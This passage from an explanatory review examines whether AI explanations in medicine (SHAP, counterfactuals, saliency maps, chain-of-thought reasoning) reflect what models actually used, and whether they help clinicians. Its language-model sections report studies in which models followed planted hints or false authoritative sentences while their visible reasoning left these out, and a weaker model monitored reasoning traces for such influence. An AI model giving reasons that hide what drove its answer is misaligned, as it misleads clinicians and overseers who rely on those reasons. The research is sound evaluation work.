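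Explanation methods can disagree even when each one calculates correctly. In the invented lactate model, removing one input at a time gives lactate 21 points and age 15, so lactate looks 1.4 times as important as age. Supplying one input at a time gives them 10 and 4 points, a ratio of 2.5, and SHAP's ratio is 1.6. With dozens of correlated inputs, the methods can also rank the inputs differently. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, lists inconsistency between methods, instability and limited fidelity to the model among the main failures of explanation in its field.

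### Counterfactuals

The invented infection model described earlier gave a 72-year-old with a lactate of 3.1 a 27% risk of death. In this example, an alert fires at 20%. If his lactate had been 2.0, the risk would have been 10% and the alert would not have fired. If he had instead been 65, the risk would have been 14%, and again the alert would not have fired. These statements are counterfactuals. A program finds one by searching for the record closest to the patient's that falls on the other side of the threshold.

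Both statements are true of the model, and anyone can check them by running it on the changed record. In that respect, counterfactuals are more reliable than LIME. But a patient usually has many possible counterfactuals, and the program shows the closest. To measure closeness, someone had to decide how many years of age count as much as 1 mmol/L of lactate. A clinician who sees only the sentence about lactate may conclude that age played no part.

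Readers can also easily mistake a counterfactual for advice. They may take "The alert would not have fired if the lactate had been 2.0" as a treatment target, but the calculation changed only the lactate value in the record. In a real patient, whatever lowered the lactate would also change his pulse, blood pressure and much else, or it would not change his condition in any important way.

The sentence is modestly useful because the doctor learns from it that the alert depends on one laboratory value. If the sample sat too long before analysis, she should repeat the test before acting on the score. Babic and colleagues similarly recommend letting users request outputs for varied inputs, which they regard as a better basis for trust than an explanation computed afterwards.

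### Saliency maps

For images, the simplest map uses the gradient. For each pixel, the program calculates how much the "pneumonia" score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter, then colours the pixels with the largest values. The gradient is the derivative ∂S/∂x, where S is the score and x is the image.

A large derivative shows that a small change to a pixel would change the model's score, which isn't quite the same as showing that the pixel contributed to the score. When a network is already close to certain, slightly brightening an obvious opacity hardly changes the score, so the opacity may stay dark on the map. Integrated gradients reduces this problem, called saturation, by adding up the derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one. Basic gradient maps also do not separate pixels that support a diagnosis from pixels that count against it, according to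 *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques for Visualizing Deep Learning*. A bright patch over a pleural effusion could therefore mark evidence against pneumonia.

Grad-CAM, the method behind many of the smooth red and blue overlays in medical papers, uses the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer contains many small grids, each recording where some pattern occurred in the image. Grad-CAM uses gradients to estimate how much each grid raised the score, adds the grids together weighted by those estimates, and keeps the positive part. It then stretches the result over the image, which gives the overlay its smooth edges. In one large study of chest X-rays, the grid measured 14 by 14, while the X-rays were usually about 2,000 pixels across. If such an image covers 40 cm of chest, each square of the grid is nearly 3 cm wide.

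### Scrambling the network

If a saliency map shows what a network used, damaging the network should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) on several networks, including one trained to recognise everyday photographs. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output, and recomputed the maps after each step, until the network had lost everything it had learned.

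Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the network was damaged, as they should. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps from the damaged network as from the intact one. Integrated gradients fell in between. Its positive and negative values, shown as colours, no longer matched those in the original map, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible after several rounds of damage, so a viewer could have missed the change.

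In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels before training. The networks memorised the shuffled labels with over 95% accuracy but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. The maps that failed these tests closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple routine that traces outlines without a trained model. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the ribs, heart and diaphragm, and a radiologist might well find the result anatomically convincing.

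*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes the test by showing that its result depends on the images and the task. When each picture contained two objects and the network had to classify only one of them, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. In a picture with a single object, a faithful map and a tracing of edges both highlight that object, so the original test may have had trouble telling them apart. The paper also acknowledges the more basic problem that nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

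Results on X-rays support the critics to some extent. Arun, Gaw and colleagues repeated the scrambling on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). They tested eight methods on two public collections, one for pneumothorax (air around the lung) and one for pneumonia. A method passed if scrambling changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray would. Grad-CAM passed on both collections, and so did guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which had failed on photographs. The other five methods failed on pneumothorax, and two of those also failed on pneumonia. A developer who wants to know whether a method depends on the network therefore has to run the test on her own network and images.

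### Maps against radiologists' outlines

Arun and colleagues also compared the maps with outlines of the abnormality on each X-ray. Their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is high when a map covers the outlined area and little outside it. They compared the maps' scores with those of networks trained specifically to locate the abnormality and of a simple baseline, the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data. This average ignores the X-ray, so it is the same for every patient.

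| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average outline, ignoring the patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

For pneumonia, seven of the eight methods did worse than the average outline. XRAI gave the most plausible maps in the study and was the only method that beat the average outline on both collections. But it was among the methods that failed the scrambling test. Its maps stayed too similar after the network had lost all its training, so they depended too little on the model they were meant to explain. XRAI divides an image into regions before scoring them, so some of the shape in its maps probably comes from the X-ray rather than the network.

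The study also compared maps from two networks of the same design, trained separately on the same pneumothorax data. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the methods scored between 0.18 and 0.64, while the networks trained to locate the abnormality scored 0.98. These low scores are weaker evidence against the methods than the scrambling, because two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways, in which case faithful maps should differ.

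Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a larger comparison from 2022, in which Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and their colleagues tested seven methods on ten findings in chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others outlined the findings independently to provide a human score. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 24% lower than the human score, and 76% lower for lung lesions. Its overlap was higher than the radiologists' for atelectasis and consolidation. It did worst on small findings and complicated shapes, as one would expect from a 14-by-14 grid.

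The result for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, is the most puzzling. The network detected them almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.97, but the brightest point of the map lay on the device in only about 36% of cases. The network may have used something other than the device, or it may have used the device and the map was wrong. Saporta's team stress that they cannot tell from their data which of these happened.

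The same doubt applies to every comparison with radiologists' outlines, because they measure plausibility. A map that correctly showed that a network relied on the letter "R" would score close to zero. *Saliency-Bench*, a newer benchmark for saliency methods, also treats alignment with human reasoning as a sign of quality, so a map that exposed a shortcut would probably score lower there too.

The networks in these studies, such as Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, are old designs, but Grad-CAM has not done better in newer work on scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which method had made them. Of these maps, 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. Maps built from the internal attention weights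 of a newer type of network did better. One radiologist's ratings are weak evidence, and like the earlier results, they concern where the colour fell rather than what the network used.

A fairer test of faithfulness checks the saliency map against the model's behavior. It starts with a degraded image, restores the areas the map ranks highest, and records how quickly the model returns to its original answer. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* uses measures of this kind on brain scans and COVID-19 chest X-rays. On one of these measures, Grad-CAM scored below a random mask for the X-rays, although its maps looked better.

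Saliency maps may also stop agreeing with clinicians when a model is used on new data. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* found that maps for glaucoma highlighted the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, as an ophthalmologist would, but only on the researchers' own photographs of eyes with glaucoma. On photographs from other sources, the maps no longer did so, even where the model's accuracy fell only slightly.

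### How maps helped to expose the COVID-19 shortcuts

The best argument for explanations comes from COVID-19 X-ray models. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt such models from descriptions in earlier papers, which had usually taken their positive and negative images from different places. For the main replica, 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, and 408 with COVID-19 came from an online collection of images cropped mostly from publications. A model could therefore predict the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the two sources.

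On new images from the same sources, the models had an area under the curve above 0.99. DeGrave and colleagues had also assembled a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain. When they tested each model on the other dataset, the area fell to between 0.70 and 0.76, losing about half of the advantage over guessing. To check other explanations for the fall, they tested simpler models and models whose positive cases all had signs that a radiologist had noted. Performance fell just as much in both.

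That comparison showed that something was wrong, and the saliency maps suggested what it was. The maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the letters that mark left and right, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image and the area around the shoulders. The researchers then trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network alters images while another tries to tell them from real ones. It produced counterfactual images by making negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These alterations changed how opaque the lungs were, as real disease would, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the image borders.

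The researchers tested their suspicion by editing the X-rays, first swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The output for the negative image rose by 13.85 in log-odds, which took the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one in two. The output for the positive image fell by 5.63, though the model still called it positive. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's output as much as the marker had, and only four raised the negative image's output more. In a similar experiment, moving the shoulders of a negative image into the top corners raised its log-odds by about 6.5.

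The maps were useful here because they pointed to something the researchers could change and measure. If the maps had been wrong, the swap would have shown it. DeGrave and colleagues also had the training data, thousands of images and the freedom to alter them. A radiologist with one overlay on one patient has none of this. If that map had happened to colour only the lungs, it would have reassured her about a model that depended heavily on the lettering.

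### The case against explanations at the bedside

A clinician needs to know what a model responded to in an image, but even a perfectly faithful heat map shows only where it was. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) describes this gap. Suppose a map highlights the lower part of the left lung in a patient with pneumonia. The model may have responded to the opacity that a radiologist would name, or equally to the border of the heart, a wire on the chest, or a texture typical of one brand of scanner, all of which lie in the highlighted area. The clinician has to guess which it was, and Ghassemi and colleagues expect her to assume that the model used the feature she would have used.

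The same gap exists for tabular data. A doctor who sees lactate at the top of a list of important features cannot tell whether the model responded to a high value or to the fact that someone ordered the test. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore see explanations as useful for developers and auditors, but would rather justify individual decisions by validating the model thoroughly in varied populations.

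Babic and colleagues call what a clinician gains from a post-hoc explanation "ersatz understanding", because the explanation may not match the actual reasons for the output but still leaves her feeling that she understands it. They also doubt that explanations help after a mistake, since an investigator would have only an approximation of the function that produced the error, and a modern system may chain together several black boxes, each with its own partial explanation. They expect accuracy to fall if regulators approve only models that simpler models can imitate well.

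Babic and colleagues would treat most medical AI like medicines, with more clinical trials for higher-risk devices. Many physicians prescribe a drug without knowing the design of its trials, relying on the regulator and other experts who have examined it. Babic and colleagues make an exception for models that help ration something scarce, such as dialysis machines. In those cases they want an interpretable model, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires rules that people can inspect beforehand.

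These objections don't apply equally to every method. The argument about imperfect imitation fits LIME well. A gradient, or a counterfactual checked by rerunning the model, is an exact fact about the black box, but a small one that is easy to read too much into. The gap that Ghassemi and colleagues describe is the more general objection, since it would remain even if engineers solved every technical problem with the maps.

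### The defenders' reply

Defenders of explanations reply that they can reveal problems that validation misses. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the chest almost as well at a new hospital as at the original one. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model can exploit it and still do well in an external test. DeGrave and colleagues therefore consider explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use. *The crucial role of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in improving health care* similarly argues that performance figures and regulatory compliance cannot by themselves ensure that a model is fair and reliable.

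The comparison with medicines also has a weakness. New drugs generally go through randomised trials, but Babic and colleagues themselves report that the US regulator had cleared most AI devices by a route that usually requires no clinical trial, only substantial equivalence to a device already on the market. A doctor who relied on approval alone would have had less evidence for these devices than she has for most drugs.

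Developers can also use explanations to improve a model, which doesn't require anyone to trust the explanations. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* describes a network that marks lesions on brain scans. Its developers computed a separate saliency map for each lesion, and in related work, features taken from the maps improved lesion detection. An explanation used this way succeeds if the network's error rate falls, which anyone can measure.

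The two sides are closer on this use of explanations than their papers' titles suggest. Babic and colleagues accept that researchers may use several approximations to generate hypotheses and improve a system, which is roughly what DeGrave and colleagues did. The two groups still disagree about whether such an audit should be compulsory. The COVID-19 models are a good reason to require one, provided that the auditor tests the suspicions the maps raise, as DeGrave and colleagues did by swapping the markers.

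The case for showing explanations to clinicians is weaker. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* finds all current approaches somewhat unsatisfactory but still argues that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output. None of the four methods reliably lets them do this today. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, consider the practical value of these methods still unproven.

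A clinician who sees an explanation can learn more from an odd one than from a sensible one. If the overlay sits on the letter "R", either the model used a shortcut or the overlay is wrong, and she has reason to set the output aside and report the case. But she cannot tell from an overlay on the lung whether the model found the pneumonia.

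## Do a language model's written reasons show how it reached its answer?

Language models can give reasons in sentences, which appears to be better than a heat map. A doctor who asks one about a patient with chest pain may get the relevant findings, a comparison of possible diagnoses and a conclusion, in the order a colleague would use. *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* likens this written reasoning, called chain of thought, to the way physicians work through a differential diagnosis. It argues that reading the reasoning lets physicians examine a recommendation and eventually trust it.

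A language model produces its reasons the same way as its answer, by predicting one fragment of text after another. No step inspects the calculation and reports on it, so the reasons may be true, false or irrelevant. Each new fragment depends on the text the model has already written, so unlike a SHAP list, reasons written before the answer can influence it, but researchers have to test whether they did.

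In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) give an example of reasoning that didn't address the question. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and it correctly chose acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", the model gave the same answer and still discussed acute mountain sickness in its reasoning. A doctor who read only the reasoning would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

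### Planting a hint

The best-known test adds a hint to a question, then checks whether the model's answer moves to the hinted option and whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. The test dates back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that hints such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them.

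In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, applied the test with six kinds of hint to reasoning models, which are trained to write at length before answering. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer, so length does not indicate that the reasoning is complete. Young tried the same kinds of hint on 12 open models and found rates from about 40% to 90%. The rates also depended on the scoring method, and three methods applied to the same cases gave results up to 13 percentage points apart.

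Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) applied the test to medicine in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, using 100 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. They added hints that named a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B". ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini Pro 2.5 85%, although the three had answered between 86% and 92% of the questions correctly without hints. Claude followed the hints about as often as the other two models did, but its explanations mentioned them about half the time, while the other models' explanations almost never did.

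A model trained to follow instructions could reasonably treat such a line as information from the examiner. Medical records mislead in more ordinary ways. For example, clinicians may copy a wrong diagnosis from note to note until it reads as established history. With such errors in mind, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one false sentence to each of 8,627 questions. The sentence was either an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct. They tested R1-14B (a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-5.4.

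| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after an invented claim | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Visible response did not mention the claim | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Visible response did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

The last two rows cover a subset of 1,153 questions and include responses in which the model resisted the false sentence. The bare assertion misled all three models more often, and their responses mentioned it less. GPT-5.4 had chosen the wrong option in 61% of the responses that didn't mention the assertion, but in only 2% of those that didn't mention an invented claim. Attributing the assertion to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points, while attributing it to the patient raised it by only 4.

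Reasoning models write a long working text, the trace, before the response that the user sees. For the two open models, the trace mentioned the false sentence in 81% to 98% of cases. The companies behind the leading commercial models withhold the full trace, so clinicians who use those models cannot read it. To estimate how much this hinders detection of corrupted answers, Linzmayer and Elhadad had a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, look for answers influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 78% of the corrupted answers using gpt-oss-120b's trace, but no more than 32% using any model's visible response. The 78% is probably optimistic, because they wrote GPT-4.1 mini's instructions after studying the same data.

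*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, for instance if it reports only some of what determined the answer. This is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", but it is little help to a clinician if the omitted factor is a wrong diagnosis in the referral letter.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

If a model's written steps produce its answer, damaging the steps should change the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this on Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and rewording it. Young reports that the effect varied widely between tasks.

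Xu and colleagues made similar edits to models' reasoning about medical exam and research questions. They deleted a step, replaced a decisive word or swapped two steps, then let the model continue from the edited text. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and 11 open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. Nine of the open models also answered without writing any reasoning, and the typical model did about as well as it did with reasoning. Xu and colleagues call reasoning that doesn't drive the answer "decorative".

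The question stayed in view throughout, however, so a model could ignore the damaged text and work out the answer again. Linzmayer and Elhadad got a different result with 40 traces from R1-14B that had reached the planted wrong answer without mentioning the false sentence. They cut each trace off at various points, added the first part to a copy of the question without the false sentence, and let the model finish. After invented claims, the wrong answer typically appeared in half of the reruns once they included about a third of the trace. After bare assertions, this took about 70% of the trace. The text did carry the error forward in these cases. They were selected cases from one small model, but they suggest that written reasoning can affect the answer.

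Afolabi and colleagues had models quote a passage from the case in each reasoning step, then blanked out the quoted passages one at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, which they interpret as a sign that the models had often justified their answers after reaching them. That interpretation seems too strong, because exam cases often contain several findings that point to the same diagnosis, and a doctor's answer would usually stay the same if one were removed. They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, but each model had originally given only 8 to 14 wrong answers.

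### Changing one detail about the patient

A model may also rely on a fact that its explanation leaves out. Researchers can test for this by changing that fact and keeping everything else the same. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, repeating the question 100 times. It chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

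They then applied the idea to 30 exam cases. They removed one detail at a time, collected 50 answers to each version, and measured how far the spread of answers moved. They also counted how often the explanations cited that detail. Their score is

faithfulness = correlation between (effect of each detail on the answers) and (share of explanations that cite it).

A score of 1 means the explanations mention details in proportion to their effect on the model's answers, and 0 means the two are unrelated. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, all with wide margins of error. In one case, a young woman with signs of anorexia had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental status on arrival affected Claude's answers the most, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had about a fifth of the effect.

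Xu and colleagues changed age, sex, severity or a negation in their questions. In 73% of cases, the answer stayed the same and the reasoning didn't mention the new detail. They treat this as their main measure of failure, but it is ambiguous because a faithful explanation need not mention a detail that made no difference, and two clinicians judged that nearly all the edits they reviewed left the original answer defensible. The more worrying cases are the roughly 17% in which the answer changed but the reasoning didn't mention the new detail. The clinicians also reviewed 75 changed answers, and both considered 10 of them harmful. In one, the model treated a sepsis-like presentation as non-urgent after the patient's demographics were changed.

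These swaps need careful design. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, changes the patient's sex and first name together but keeps the complaint, vital signs, history and drugs the same. It leaves out conditions such as pregnancy, where the swap would make no sense. It also replaces some names with others associated with the same sex and race, which shows how much the name alone matters.

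*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of their own answers help to predict their behaviour. In one failure it reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned over $50,000 and cited occupation as the main reason. The prediction reversed when the researchers changed the person's race and marital status, which the explanation had not mentioned. A model's explanations can therefore be informative in general and still be wrong about one patient.

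### Looking inside the model

All these tests compare inputs with outputs. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine its activations, the long list of numbers that each layer computes for every fragment of text. A single activation seldom stands for anything recognisable. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. Its training minimises

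error in rebuilding the original list + λ × number of non-zero entries.

The few non-zero entries, called features, are often easier to recognise. *PSF-Med* (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to MedGemma 4B, a medical model, and about 77 of some 16,000 features were active for each fragment. To name a feature, researchers look at the passages or images that activate it most strongly. In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024), one feature responded to bowel obstruction, another to orthopaedic rods and screws, and a third to piercings. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026), 10 features preserved up to 88% of an image model's performance on later tasks. A radiologist could read a list of 10 features, but not the calculation behind each one.

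Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used the method on two of Google's Gemma 2 models and a collection of discharge summaries. The feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Ahsan and Wallace then turned this feature up while the models read 500 hospital summaries and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Turning up a feature for white patients had little effect. The prompt required the models to state the patient's race first, but they never gave race as a factor in their reasoning. In one case, the model cited stress and psychiatric medication instead.

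Here the internal analysis revealed an influence that the written reasons left out. But the intervention was artificial. In more realistic tasks, such as deciding on pain relief, switching off the race features barely changed the outputs. Simply telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the bias in four of five tasks.

Feature names can also mislead. An existing catalogue described one feature as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the discharge summaries it responded to heart valve replacements. And feature lists can miss important information. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of credit decisions, sparse autoencoders found no feature for race, although changing the activations directly showed that racial information affected the decisions.

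A clinician can't do this analysis at the bedside. It requires the model's weights, which are not public for closed models such as ChatGPT, and researchers who can interpret the features on clinical text. She can ask a vendor whether anyone has looked for features linked to race and tested what happens when they change. Researchers can test a worrying feature further by altering patient records, much as the COVID-19 researchers followed up their saliency maps by swapping side markers. If the search finds nothing, the model may still be biased.

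### Reasons as evidence and reasons as an argument

The tests above show that a model's written reasons are weak evidence of what caused its answer. A clinician can also treat them as an argument for the answer and check that argument on its merits. Xu and colleagues note that reasoning which didn't drive an answer may still help a reader audit it.

*Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors* gives an example of a flaw that a clinician can catch this way. A model wrote that the patient was not intubated but concluded that the patient belonged in the category for invasive ventilation. Invasive ventilation requires intubation, so any intensive care doctor could reject the argument without knowing anything about the model.

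Suppose a model suggests pulmonary embolism in a breathless woman and cites a pulse of 118, a swollen left calf and a recent operation. Her doctor can look up the pulse, examine the calf and ask about the operation. If all three are right, the doctor has good grounds to investigate further, even if the model took the diagnosis from the referral letter. If the calf is normal, the argument for embolism is weaker, however the model reached its answer. Claims about research or guidelines need checking against their sources, as a later section describes.

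This kind of check covers only what the model wrote. Three true findings can make a good case for embolism while the text leaves out a chest X-ray that shows pneumonia, so the doctor still has to review the record herself. The check also takes expertise. In a small comparison by Afolabi and colleagues, five physicians rated ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions higher than the other models' answers, while ten lay people saw little difference. In *Intelligence without intuition*, five experts judged three reasoning models competent or proficient on musculoskeletal cases but still found weaknesses in their logical coherence. The next section describes a trial with radiologists that addresses whether explanations improve the decisions of the clinicians who read them.

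The doctor can also run a simple version of the hint test herself by deleting the suspected diagnosis from the referral letter and asking the model again. If it no longer suggests embolism, its first answer may only have repeated the letter, and she should not count it as a second opinion.

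## Do explanations help clinicians decide better?

Whether explanations improve decisions is a separate question from whether they match the model. A radiologist may ignore a faithful overlay, or may look again at an area because of a misplaced one and find a nodule she had missed. Researchers test the effect on decisions by showing explanations to some clinicians, withholding them from others and counting the errors. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 13 studies that measured the effect on performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

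### Appropriate reliance

Most of these studies report average accuracy, which can mislead. Suppose a model is right in nine cases out of ten and clinicians on their own are right in seven. Even an explanation made of random words will probably raise their average accuracy if it makes them follow the model more often. But they will also follow it in the tenth case, where they might have caught the mistake. A useful explanation has to produce appropriate reliance, meaning that clinicians follow the model when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Researchers can see this only if they count these two kinds of case separately.

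In the preprint *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and cites the passages it used. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, looked at CORA's answer and passages, and then kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

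Two rates describe how the physicians handled CORA's advice when only one of them was right:

good advice accepted = wrong answers corrected / cases where the physician was wrong and CORA right = 110 / 171 = 64%

bad advice resisted = right answers kept / cases where the physician was right and CORA wrong = 31 / 48 = 65%

A physician who always followed CORA's advice would score 100% and 0%, and one who always ignored it would score 0% and 100%. The actual physicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but when CORA contradicted their right answers, they gave up about a third of them.

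The second rate requires an unaided answer from each clinician, and many experiments don't collect one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which residents read breast images, counts an answer as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. Some residents would have made the same mistake alone, so this method probably overstates the AI's influence.

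### The pull of a wrong suggestion

Wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image had a suggested rating beside it, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which presumably built some trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

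| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The two columns come from different mammograms, so some of the fall could reflect harder images. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem because its nine readers saw every brain scan both with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers chose the rating "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Among moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The exact figures are uncertain with so few readings, but inexperienced readers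 were the easiest to mislead in both experiments.

If explanations are to work as a safeguard, they have to weaken this pull.

### Image explanations and a biased model

The largest direct test is a randomised trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Regulatory guidance had called for explanations to limit the harm from model errors, and the trial tested whether they do. It recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. The trial used nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

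The clinicians worked without AI in two cases, and their accuracy was 73.0%. In six others they saw a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

| Change in accuracy from 73.0% | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
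| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered 2.3 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations could have done slight harm or undone more than half of the damage. But if the true effect is near the observed one, clinicians who see a biased model with explanations still do much worse than clinicians with no AI.

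The average effect in the trial also depends on the mix of cases. Half of the AI cases came from the biased model, and clinicians with explanations lost about 2 points on average across the six. If only one of the six had been biased and clinicians had reacted the same way, they would have gained about 2 points, and a hospital that looked only at that average would have concluded that the tool was safe.

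### Written reasoning in radiology

Written reasoning might protect clinicians better than an overlay, because a radiologist can read an argument and disagree with it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz, using a short history and a CT or MRI scan. One group had no AI. The other three each saw a different kind of output from GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief justifications, or written reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

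| Form of GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Written reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Where the table gives a range, the two ends are the rates for outputs with correct explanations and for outputs with incorrect ones. Radiologists who read the written reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

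Their data support the gain in accuracy better than they support this account of it. GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, getting 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. One more correct case in 20 could raise accuracy by up to 5 points, so better advice could account for much of the 7.2-point gain. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the correctness of the output in a regression, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with written reasoning as with a diagnosis only.

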